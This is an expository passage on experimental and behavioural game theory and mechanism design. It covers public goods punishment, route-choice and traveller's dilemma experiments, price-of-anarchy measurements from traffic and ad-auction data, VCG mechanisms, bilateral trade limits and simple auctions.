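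Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline in contributions to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than them. If everyone starts at 10 tokens and then contributes 80% of the previous round's average, each person contributes only 1.3 tokens in the tenth round, although nobody in the group is a free rider by preference. Another explanation is that people learn they earn more by not contributing, but this makes it hard to explain why contributions jumped back up when James Andreoni unexpectedly restarted the game in a 1988 study.

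### Whether punishment pays for itself

Fehr and Gächter also let group members see what the others had contributed and then punish them by paying to reduce their earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round, and each additional point cost the punisher more. Punishing earns the punisher no money, so purely selfish players would never do it and contributions would stay at zero. But people punished free riders heavily, and the further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more they were punished.

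With punishment, average contributions in groups that stayed together rose to about 17 tokens. That gives each person 30.2 tokens a round before the cost of punishment, compared with 24.5 in groups without it. Punishment therefore raises net earnings only if it destroys less than 5.7 tokens per person per round, counting both what punishers pay and what their targets lose. In the early rounds, punishment lowered net earnings. By the last rounds, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, because the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep contributions high.

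Whether punishment raises a group's net earnings depends on how long the group lasts. In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment raised net earnings only in the longer games.

People may also choose the rule for themselves. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach reported an experiment in 2006 in which 84 participants decided before each of 30 rounds whether to join a community with sanctions or one without. Only about a third chose sanctions in the first round, and they earned less than the others. Contributions then rose to nearly the maximum in the community with sanctions and collapsed in the other. By the end, more than 90% of participants had chosen sanctions, and even after paying for the sanctions they were earning more than people in the other community.

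Punishment works better in some places than in others. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same kind of experiment in 16 cities and found that in some of them people often punished high contributors as well as low ones, which kept cooperation from growing much. Net earnings in tokens are only a partial measure of welfare here, because they leave out any satisfaction people get from punishing and any resentment they feel at being punished.

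### Route choice in the laboratory

The route-choice models in the previous section produced large daily swings in traffic. Reinhard Selten and colleagues had 18 people choose between two roads 200 times in a similar situation. A trip took 6 + 2n minutes on the main road and 12 + 3n minutes on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. At equilibrium, 12 people use the main road, 6 use the side road, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

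The average numbers were very close to the equilibrium, but people kept switching until the end. If the number on the main road averages 12, total travel time averages 540 minutes plus 5 times the variance of that number. A standard deviation of two drivers would therefore add 20 minutes, or less than 4%. People in a small group can keep switching and still lose far less time than drivers who all switch together.

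Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested Braess's paradox in 2009, also with groups of 18. Each player started a round with 400 points and paid a travel cost from them. Each of the two routes had one stretch that cost every user 10 points times the number of users, and another that always cost 210. At equilibrium, nine people take each route, pay 90 + 210 = 300, and keep 100. They then added a free link that joined the two congestible stretches. If all 18 players use it, each pays 180 + 180 = 360 and keeps 40. Anyone who went back to an old route would pay 390.

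Without the link, players divided themselves almost evenly. With it, more and more of them used the new route over the rounds, and average earnings fell towards the equilibrium level. Repeated experience of which route is faster is therefore enough to produce the paradox, even if drivers aren't perfectly rational.

### The traveller's dilemma

In other games, people ignore an equilibrium and do much better as a result. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported a clear case in 2001. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it also gets a reward of R and the other pays a penalty of R. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount.

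Suppose R is 5 and both claim 300. Either could claim 299 instead and receive 304. The other would then want to claim 298, and so on down. For any reward above 1 cent, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

When R was 180, about 80% of participants claimed 180. When R was 5, about the same share claimed 300 or close to it. Two people who both claim 300 receive a total of 600 cents, compared with 360 at equilibrium. The equilibrium is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain why people behaved so differently.

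### Quantal response and level-k reasoning

Quantal response models assume that people make mistakes, and make costly ones less often. In the standard version, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × expected payoff),

where λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoff differences. At λ = 0, choices are completely random, and as λ grows they approach best replies. In a quantal response equilibrium, players base their expected payoffs on the others' actual choice probabilities, mistakes included.

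For Bill and Rose, keeping a cap always pays 1 more than giving it away, so the odds of keeping are e^λ to 1. If λ = 1, each keeps their cap 73% of the time and gives it away 27%. Every gift raises the total payoff by 1, so the total averages 2.54 instead of the 2 they get when both keep their caps.

In the traveller's dilemma, if the other player claims 300, then claiming 299 instead of 300 earns 4 cents more when the reward R is 5 and 179 cents more when R is 180. With λ = 0.1 for each cent of payoff, a player is about 1.5 times as likely to claim 299 as 300 when R is 5, and about 60 million times as likely when R is 180. A small reward therefore does little to start the undercutting.

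Level-k models drop the assumption that players predict one another correctly. A level-0 player chooses without strategic thought, often at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose that level-0 players pick any whole number of cents from 180 to 300 with equal probability. A level-1 player who raises a claim from c to c + 1 gains a cent against each of the 300 − c higher claims. But the player loses the reward against a claim of c + 1 and has to pay the penalty against a claim of c. The raise is therefore worthwhile only if

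300 − c > 2R.

When R is 5, this holds until the claim reaches 290, so a level-1 player claims 290. When R is 180, it never holds, so a level-1 player claims 180. These predictions are close to what most participants did. When R is 5, a level-2 player claims 289 and a level-3 player claims 288, so a player would need 111 levels of reasoning to reach 180.

Both models are flexible enough to fit a lot of behaviour after the fact, because the analyst can choose λ or what level-0 players do. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response can fit any behaviour in a single game if the analyst places no restrictions on the mistakes. A more demanding test is to estimate the model in one game and use it to predict play in another. Neither model explains costly punishment unless the payoffs include something besides the player's own money.

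### How assuming equilibrium can build in the answer

To estimate realised welfare from field data, analysts infer people's preferences from their behaviour, use those preferences to value the outcomes people received, and then calculate or bound the best possible total. They usually infer preferences by assuming equilibrium and looking for preferences or costs that would make everyone's observed choice a best reply.

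Pigou's two roads show how assuming equilibrium can mislead an analyst. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 drivers are on each road, perhaps because a radio station told half of them to use the wide one. This split is optimal, so the true ratio of actual to optimal travel time is 1. An analyst has counted the cars but not timed them, and assumes equilibrium. Since the wide road takes 1 minute, the analyst infers that the narrow road also takes 1 minute with 500 drivers on it, and concludes that it takes x/500 minutes with x drivers. It really takes x/1000. Under the mistaken formula, the current total is 1,000 driver-minutes and the best total is 875, with 250 drivers on the narrow road. The analyst therefore reports a price of anarchy of 1.14 instead of 1.

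Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, applied an equilibrium assumption of this kind to real data. They inferred how many vehicles were on each road from average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts. They then looked for the delay function that would bring those flows closest to equilibrium. On three highway networks, the estimated price of anarchy for the evening period in April averaged about 1.5.

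On the middle-sized network, the daily figures ranged from about 1 to more than 2.2 and did not obviously correlate with those for a larger network containing the same roads. The estimate for a given day therefore depends heavily on where the analyst draws the network's boundary, as well as on whether drivers were at equilibrium.

### Estimating values from low regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, studied auctions for advertisements next to search results, where advertisers bid an amount per click and those who rank higher get more clicks. Bidders and search terms change constantly, so it is doubtful that play has settled into equilibrium. The method therefore makes a weaker assumption, only that each advertiser has low regret.

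For example, suppose an advertiser with no regret paid $100 for 100 clicks in a week. According to the auction records, a higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140. The 20 extra clicks cannot have been worth more than the extra $40, so a click is worth at most $2. A lower bid would have brought 70 clicks for $55. The 30 clicks it would have lost must be worth at least the $45 saved, so a click is worth at least $1.50.

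If the advertiser may have a regret of up to $3 for the week, the range widens to between $1.40 and $2.15. In general, a value v per click is consistent with a regret of ε if, for every alternative bid,

v × (extra clicks) ≤ (extra cost) + ε.

The result is a set of possible pairs of value and regret, rather than a single value that is correct only if the bidder was playing a best reply.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine advertising accounts that often changed their bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each advertisement, they estimated the bidder's value as the one that minimized regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. About 30% of the advertisements in an account had almost no regret or negative regret. For the rest, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which suggests that many bidders were still learning.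 Bids averaged around 60% of the estimated values. If each advertisement's true value stayed the same all week, its true relative regret was at least as high as these figures, because the method picks the value that minimizes it.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tests the regret-based method on bidders whose values the experimenters had set. Its estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods. But only bidders with high values came close to minimising regret, while those with low values bid too much.

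An experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Peysakhovich, which Tardos describes in *Learning and Games, day 3*, gives more reason for caution. A seller knows that a car is worth v to them, between 0 and 10. The buyer values it at v + 3 but does not know v. The buyer names a price and gets the car if the price is at least v. If every v is equally likely, the buyer's best price is 3, which earns 0.45 a round on average. The buyers learnt v after each round, and their next bids were closer to it than a good learning rule would produce. A buyer who always bid exactly the last v would lose 0.17 a round on average and would never stop having regret. An analyst who assumed low regret would misjudge what the car was worth to that buyer.

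### Bounding welfare in auctions from bids

An analyst can bound the welfare loss without estimating each bidder's value. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2015) starts from the 63% guarantee for first-price auctions, which holds even under the worst possible relationship between the seller's revenue and the bids that each bidder has to beat. With bidding data, an analyst can measure this relationship.

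For each bidder, take the average of the highest competing bid. Let μ be the largest of these averages divided by average revenue. Equilibrium welfare is then at least

(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

of the optimum. In a first-price auction, μ is never more than 1, which gives the familiar 63%. If μ is 0.5, the guarantee rises to 79%. The reason is that a bidder with a high value who is losing could have won by bidding more. If that would have been cheap, the bidder's failure to do so is evidence that little value was going to waste.

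Hoy and colleagues extended the formula to other auctions and applied it to a week of Bing data for eleven search phrases. Worst-case theory gives no guarantee for Bing's ranking rule and only about 34% for a simpler one. Using the data, they obtained guarantees between 78% and 83% for nine of the phrases, and 51% and 32% for the other two. They report an average of approximately 80%, which is close to the median of 79%, but the mean is 73%.

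These guarantees are lower limits, so the phrase at 32% may have been perfectly efficient. They also assume equilibrium, but only in the sense that no bidder could profit by changing its bid. If bidders have as much regret as many did in the study of advertising accounts, the guarantees are weaker.

### Measured losses in road traffic

If only travel time counts, an analyst can compare actual trips with a lower limit on the optimal travel time without knowing people's preferences. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) did this with 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds. It compared each student's morning trip to school with the time Google's directions service gave for the trip in light traffic. Because no routing plan can make trips faster than they would be in light traffic, total actual time divided by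 total light-traffic time is an upper limit on the ratio of actual to optimal travel time, whether or not the students were at equilibrium.

The average ratio was 1.34. The theoretical bound is about 2.15 for the delay functions that engineers commonly use, in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. The ratio was much higher for cars (1.86) than for public transport (1.18). Ideal car trips averaged just under 12 minutes, so car users lost up to about 10 minutes each, compared with about 5 for users of public transport.

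The estimate also depends on the benchmark. An earlier paper, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), put the overall ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. The lower figure came from comparing trips with Google's times in heavy traffic, which are the times one traveller could achieve given everyone else's choices. Trips could take more or less time than that under coordinated routing, so 1.11 is not a reliable lower limit.

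Monnot and colleagues also checked whether students could have travelled faster. About 94% of those who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route, so most had settled into a routine. The researchers compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same kind of transport. Excluding the fastest student in each group, the median difference was 4 minutes 40 seconds, and the mean was about 6 minutes on trips that averaged around 29 minutes.

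Some of that difference is probably luck, since the fastest person on a given day may have caught more green lights. Of 230 groups with the same members on at least two days, the same student was fastest every time in 113, or about half. In a group of two, chance alone would produce that result half the time over two days. The comparison also misses faster routes that nobody in the group used, so it measures neither true regret nor an upper limit on it.

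The price of anarchy can be low even when traffic is bad. If 10,000 drivers used Pigou's roads instead of 1,000, total travel time would be 10,000 driver-minutes at equilibrium and 9,750 at the optimum. The ratio would be only 1.03 because almost everyone would have to take the slow road under any plan. Monnot and colleagues prefer the comparison with empty roads partly because it also includes the delay that better routing could not remove.

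Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, used the Singapore data to improve the theoretical bound itself. In Pigou's example, the narrow road takes no time when it is empty, so the wide road is infinitely slower by comparison. Real commuters rarely consider such unequal routes. For close to 80% of those in the data, the routes they considered differed by less than a factor of two when free of traffic. Restricting routes in this way lowers the bound for the engineers' delay functions:

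| Slowest route considered, compared with the fastest, on empty roads | Bound for any network | Bound if routes never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Equally fast | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 1.5 times as long | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Up to 2 times as long | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| No limit | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The lower bounds apply only if everyone restricts their choices, and about a fifth of the commuters fell outside the factor of two. Still, the table shows that a traffic survey can replace a worst case with a more realistic one, and that the layout of the network matters once the most extreme routes are excluded.

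Simulations can explore changes that nobody has tried, but they again assume equilibrium. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculated equilibria on maps of main roads. At the traffic volumes where the gap was widest, total travel time was 30% above the optimum in Boston, 28% in New York and 24% in London. They also found that closing any one of six road links in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would reduce travel time in that city. But all the simulated traffic in each city went from one starting point to one destination, so a different set of roads might be worth closing with realistic journeys.

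Any such figure also depends on how the analyst adds up different people's welfare. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) shows this for Zurich, using a simplified network of 525 road links and 14,178 trips from a calibrated simulation. Even without tolls, the price of anarchy depended on how far welfare was assumed to be comparable across user groups. Inefficiency tended to rise and then fall as the toll increased, but the toll at which it peaked also depended on that assumption. Two analysts with the same traffic data could therefore disagree about whether a particular toll is an improvement.

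## Changing the rules so that self-interested choices serve the population

When a population is losing welfare, someone with authority over the rules may be able to change them, and mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants do or report into an outcome and payments. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the subject the "engineering" side of economic theory, because the designer starts from the desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. Eric Maskin, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics for this work, gave the example of city traffic in an interview with Serious Science. To improve traffic, a city could ban cars, charge drivers according to where they go, tax petrol, or keep some number plates off the road on certain days, and the theory helps the city find the best combination.

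The procedure has four steps:

1. State the goal, by listing the outcome that should result from each combination of preferences people might have. Economists call this list a social choice rule.
2. Choose an equilibrium concept, which is a prediction of how people will play. The safest choice is to require a strategy-proof mechanism, in which reporting one's true preferences is never worse than any other report. Nash equilibrium also requires people to anticipate one another correctly. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each person does as well as possible on average, given their beliefs about what the others privately know.
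3. Choose the actions open to people, and the outcome and payments that follow from them.
4. Check that people would take part voluntarily and that the payments add up without a subsidy.

The designer rarely knows people's preferences. A government that knew what a bridge was worth to everyone could simply decide whether to build it, but it has to get this information from people who may gain by misstating it.

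### A toll on Pigou's narrow road

Authorities can solve some problems with very little private information. In Pigou's example, all 1,000 drivers take the narrow road and spend a total of 1,000 driver-minutes, although an even split would take only 750. At that split, each driver on the narrow road delays the others by a total of half a minute. If the authorities charge a toll on the narrow road worth half a minute of a driver's time, drivers compare x/1000 + 1/2 on the narrow road, where x is the number of drivers using it, with 1 on the wide one. These are equal at x = 500, so the toll produces the optimal split.

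The toll alone leaves the drivers no better off. Those on the narrow road travel for half a minute and pay a toll equivalent to another half, while those on the wide road travel for a minute, so together they still bear the equivalent of 1,000 minutes. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, which is worth 250 driver-minutes. If the authorities divide it equally among all 1,000 drivers, each bears the equivalent of 0.75 minutes instead of 1. The refund must not depend on which road a driver takes, because refunding only narrow-road users would cancel the toll.

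Drivers can gain even without a refund if they value time differently. Suppose a minute is worth 10 cents to half of them and 30 cents to the other half, and the toll is 10 cents. The half-minute saved on the narrow road is worth 5 cents to the first group and 15 to the second, so only the second group pays the toll. Each driver in that group now has a combined time and toll cost of 25 cents instead of 30, while the cost to each driver in the first group stays at 10 cents. Any toll between 5 and 15 cents gives the same split, so the authorities need only a rough idea of what time is worth to drivers.

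### The revelation principle

The revelation principle makes it manageable to search the unlimited variety of auctions, votes and bargaining procedures that designers could choose from. A designer can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with a direct mechanism, in which people report their private information and reporting it honestly is an equilibrium.

Suppose two people bid in a first-price auction, and each believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At equilibrium, each bids half their value. The auctioneer could instead ask each bidder for their value and bid half of it on their behalf. A bidder with a value of 80 who reports it honestly wins with probability 0.8 and gains 40, for an average gain of 32. If they reported 60, they would gain 50 with probability 0.6, for an average of 30. If they reported 100, they would always win but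 gain only 30.

A bidder gains nothing from a false report, because it has the same effect as a different bid in the original auction, where the bidder was already making the best bid. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, argue in general that anyone with a reason to lie in the direct mechanism would have had a reason to lie to themselves in the original game. The proof applies to every mechanism and every equilibrium, so if no honest direct mechanism achieves a goal, no other procedure can achieve it at equilibrium.

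The principle has two limits. In this example, honesty is a bidder's best strategy only if the other bidder is honest too, so the direct version of a first-price auction is not strategy-proof. The designer also reproduces only one equilibrium, and the direct mechanism may have others that are worse.

### Charging people for their effect on others

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally believed that no group could fund public goods efficiently, because people would understate what the goods were worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found payments that make it in each person's interest to report that value truthfully. William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions, so economists call these Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

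Suppose a project costs 90, which three residents would share equally. They value it at 60, 40 and 10. Under the rule, the project goes ahead if the reported values add up to at least the cost, and any resident whose report changes the decision pays an extra charge equal to the loss this causes the other two.

| Resident | Value | Value minus cost share | Total for the other two | Extra payment | Final gain |
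|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 60 | 30 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Second** | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Third** | 10 | −20 | 40 | 0 | −20 |

The project goes ahead with a surplus of 20, but it would not have gone ahead without the first resident. The others together would have been better off by 10 without the project, so the first resident pays an extra 10. None of the others changes the decision, so they pay nothing extra.

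No resident can gain by lying. The first resident's report affects whether the project goes ahead, but not the size of the extra payment, which depends only on the others' reports. The third resident would gain 20 by stopping the project, but would have to pay 40, the amount the others would lose.

The extra 10 must leave the group, because sharing it among the residents would reward false claims. If they shared it equally, the second resident could claim a value of 21 instead of 40. The project would still go ahead, but the first resident's extra payment would rise from 10 to 29, and the second resident's share of it from 3.33 to 9.67. Sending the money out of the group leaves the residents with only 10 of the project's surplus of 20. The other 10 is lost if the money is wasted, but it still counts toward total welfare if it goes to people outside the group.

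The Academy describes another version without equal cost shares, in which each person pays the cost minus everyone else's reported value. The first resident pays 40, the second pays 20 and the third receives 10. Each gains 20, the project's whole surplus, and so wants whatever is best for the group. But these payments raise only 50 towards a project that costs 90, whereas the version with equal cost shares collects 10 more than the cost.

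Residents can also cheat together. If the second resident claims 50 instead of 40, the first no longer changes the decision and saves the extra 10, at no cost to the second. In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) prove that when preferences vary enough, and do so smoothly, no efficient strategy-proof mechanism can prevent such collusion, even if only one particular pair can collude. In a large population, however, a small group is unlikely to gain much per person from colluding.

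### Why the budget rarely balances

In a Groves mechanism, each person receives the total value that everyone else reports for the outcome, plus an amount that does not depend on their own report. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if preferences can vary widely enough, every strategy-proof mechanism with efficient decisions has this form. They also proved that the payments cannot always balance, so a different formula would not solve the budget problem.

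To see why, let S be the highest total value available, given everyone's reports, and let hᵢ be the part of person i's payment that does not depend on i's report. With n people, the payments add up to

(n − 1)·S + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

For this to be zero whatever people report, S must be a sum of terms that each leave out somebody's report. Suppose two neighbours are considering a project that costs 90, and each may value it at anything from 0 to 60. If S were one term for the first neighbour plus another for the second, then

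S(60, 60) + S(0, 0) = S(60, 0) + S(0, 60).

But S(60, 60) is 30 and the other three values of S are zero. The surplus exists only because both neighbours want the project, and each must be credited with all of it to have an incentive to report honestly.

Laffont and Maskin discuss an exception. Suppose each of n people values an amount K of a public good at θK − K²/2, where θ differs between people. The highest total value is then the square of the sum of the θs, divided by 2n. Each term of the expanded square involves at most two people, so with three or more people every term omits at least one person's θ and the payments can balance. Laffont and Maskin show that balance is impossible for several other simple formulas.

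Designers can balance the budget in more cases if honesty only has to be the best choice on average. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a designer can do this by paying each person the average effect of their report on the others and collecting that money from the others. Nobody can change their own charge, because it depends only on other people's reports. But the designer has to know how preferences are distributed. Participation also has to be compulsory, because some people will expect to lose once they know their own preferences.

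Voluntary participation can make the problem much worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if a public project needs unanimous consent, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests this result may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where unanimity was required.

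### Why two traders miss good deals

Private information also causes losses in a market with just one buyer and one seller. Suppose the seller's cost, c, and the buyer's value, v, are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each trader knows only their own number. If they traded whenever v was above c, their combined gains would average 1/6.

A designer can keep the buyer honest by charging c, the lowest report that would still have won the object. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive v. Each trader then gains v − c, so together they gain twice what the trade creates. Somebody has to pay the difference, which also averages 1/6.

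Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other payments reduce this subsidy, even if honesty only has to be each trader's best choice on average. A buyer can imitate one with a slightly lower value, so a buyer's expected gains must rise with value at least fast enough to deter this. Likewise, a seller can imitate one with a slightly higher cost, so a seller's expected gains must rise fast enough as cost falls. The gains needed to keep both sides honest add up to more than trade produces. The theorem holds for any two traders who can each refuse to take part and whose values are independent, if the ranges of their values overlap and every value in each range is possible. By the revelation principle, it holds however they bargain.

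Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for the uniform example produces a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) reports that the average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum of 1/6. A simple procedure can achieve this, in which both traders name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

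| Procedure | Trade takes place when | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficient trade with a subsidy of 1/6** | v is above c | 1/6 | 100% |
| **Splitting the difference, best equilibrium** | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| **Fixed price of 1/2** | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| **Broker who maximises profit** | v exceeds c by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

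A fixed price is attractive because neither trader needs to think about the other's strategy, and the average gain is only slightly lower. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain. The outcome also depends heavily on the designer's aims. The broker's procedure halves the gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

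Full efficiency is possible if some assumptions change. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 captures every possible gain from trade. With many buyers and sellers, the efficiency loss becomes small. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two traders can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their preferences strongly enough.

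Giving traders less information can also help. Suppose the buyer learns only whether v is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether c is below 2/3. Trading at a price of 1/2 then yields an average gain of 4/27, or 89% of the possible gain. Some of these trades lose value, but others would not have happened if the traders had known v and c exactly. Schottmüller finds that well-chosen partial information can raise the share to 97.5%.

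### Choosing without payments

VCG mechanisms charge people for the loss their influence on the decision causes others. Groups often have to decide without such payments, for example when voters elect a candidate. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite.

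Ordinary voting can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose four voters like A best, three like B best and two like C best, and the option with the most votes wins. If C's supporters prefer B to A, they do better by voting for B, which then beats A by five votes to four.

Strategy-proofness excludes every other rule. Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes their ranking without moving A below any option they had ranked it above. If B now won, the voter would have a reason to lie either before or after the change. If they originally preferred B to A, they would have done better by submitting the new ranking at the start. If they originally preferred A, they still do, and would now do better by submitting the old one. So A must still win. This property can be used to prove that the choice between any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. By Arrow's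 impossibility theorem, discussed earlier with welfare measures, the rule must then be a dictatorship.

The theorem does not apply if people's preferences have a known structure. If three flatmates prefer temperatures of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite, they can choose the median, 20. The flatmate who prefers 18 could change the median only by claiming to want more than 20, which would make the room warmer. Payments also provide structure, because everybody prefers to pay less.

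Another response is to settle for Nash equilibrium instead of strategy-proofness. Laffont and Maskin (1982) note in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* that results have been more encouraging for this weaker requirement. But relying on Nash equilibrium brings back the problem of multiple equilibria.

### Removing the bad equilibria

When a buyer and a seller trade at the midpoint of their offers, one equilibrium is for the buyer always to offer 0 and the seller always to ask for 1, so that they never trade. Even a strategy-proof mechanism can have bad equilibria. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the item at 100 and Bob values it at 10. If Bob bids 101 and Alice bids 0, Bob wins and pays nothing. Alice would have to pay 101 to beat him, so neither can gain by changing their bid alone, and welfare is a tenth of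 the optimum. This equilibrium is unlikely because Bob has to bid far more than the item is worth to him, but it exists even though bidding honestly is always a best response.

Full implementation, in which every equilibrium is good, is easy to achieve in the stag hunt. Suppose a planner promises 3.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag now yields 4 if the other hunter also hunts stag and 3.5 if not, while hunting hare always yields 3. Both therefore hunt stag, whatever they expect of each other, so the planner never has to pay.

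In an example from Maskin, an energy authority must choose one energy source for Alice and Bob without knowing which is best. Their rankings depend on how much they care about the future.

| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Authority's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They care mainly about the present** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| **They care a lot about the future** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

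Alice and Bob know which row is true, but the authority does not. Asking them fails, because Alice always prefers gas to oil and Bob always prefers oil to gas. The authority can have them play this game instead:

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice chooses Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

If Alice and Bob care mainly about the present, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does. Alice then prefers Top, and they get oil. If they care a lot about the future, Alice does better with Bottom. Bob then prefers Right, and they get gas. Each case has only one equilibrium, and it gives the outcome the authority wants.

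Maskin proved that full implementation, which requires every equilibrium outcome to be right, is possible only if the goal satisfies a condition called monotonicity. Suppose an outcome is right for one set of preferences. Monotonicity requires it to remain right when preferences change, provided it does not fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. This condition is necessary because, at an equilibrium that produces the outcome, nobody prefers anything they could get by changing their own choice. That is still true if the outcome has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so the same choices are still an equilibrium and their outcome must be right.

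The condition causes difficulty when the goal is to maximise the sum of payoffs. Suppose Ann wants a park and Ben wants a car park, and Ben's preference becomes so much stronger that the car park now gives the higher total. Neither person's ranking has changed, so no mechanism that offers only these two options can switch from the park to the car park. Payments help by adding options. With his stronger preference, Ben may rank the car park with a charge of 50 above the park with no charge, which he did not do before.

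With at least three people, monotonicity is also enough if the goal satisfies no veto power, which requires it to allow any outcome that everyone except possibly one person ranks first. A third person helps because if there are only two people and they disagree about what has happened, the designer may be unable to tell which of them has deviated.

The mechanisms that economists use to prove this general result are hard to take seriously as practical rules. In a typical one, everyone reports the whole group's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. If the reports disagree too much, whoever named the highest number gets their proposal. This eliminates unwanted equilibria because anyone could do better by naming a higher number. Critics such as Matthew Jackson have objected that people in that situation have no best choice, so equilibrium theory does not predict what they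 will do.

These mechanisms also require people to know one another's preferences, and the basic versions ignore equilibria in which people randomise. The designer must also be willing to enforce bad outcomes. Even in the energy game, if Alice and Bob ended up with coal by mistake, both would prefer the authority's intended choice and could ask for it. The promise to the stag hunters avoids most of these problems, because each hunter only has to know their own payoffs and trust the planner to pay.

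### Simple auctions with a guaranteed share

A second-price auction for a single item is simple and maximizes total welfare if people bid honestly. That maximum is much harder to reach with many items. In a VCG auction of 20 items, a bidder may have to report values for 1,048,575 different packages, and the auctioneer must then find the best division of the items among the bidders.

VCG auctions are also vulnerable to bidders who use false names. Suppose a developer will pay 100 for two plots of land together but has no use for just one. A speculator who values the pair at 10 enters under two names, and each name bids 100 for a different plot. Both names win, and neither pays anything because removing it would leave the other bidders' total reported value at 100. Welfare is 10 instead of 100, although no single bidder could have gained by lying under one name.

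The alternative is to use a simple auction and prove that its equilibria are never too bad. Hartline and colleagues use a version of smoothness that counts the seller's revenue separately. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if bidders could switch, one at a time, to bids that would give them a combined payoff of at least

λ × (optimal welfare) − μ × (current revenue).

Adding the revenue, as in the earlier first-price example, shows that equilibrium welfare is at least λ times the optimum when μ is no more than 1. If μ is larger, the guaranteed share is λ/μ. The 63% guarantee for simultaneous first-price auctions does not cover items that complement one another, and guarantees for those are weaker. For one simple auction, Hartline and colleagues list a share of 63% divided by d, where d measures how strongly the items complement one another. At d = 2, the share is about 32%.

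These guarantees also hold when bidders are no-regret learners. The full efficiency of a VCG auction, however, depends on people bidding honestly under their real names, and some misreport even when honesty is their best strategy. The case for exact design is therefore stronger when preferences are easy to describe and the designer can verify who is taking part, while the case for simple auctions is stronger when there are many items that do not strongly complement one another.

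A similar compromise is possible in markets with both buyers and sellers. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Babaioff, Cai and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers responded to Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by settling for approximate efficiency and looking for simple mechanisms that keep participation voluntary, make honesty worthwhile and avoid a deficit. Other researchers now use machine learning to search for good mechanisms.

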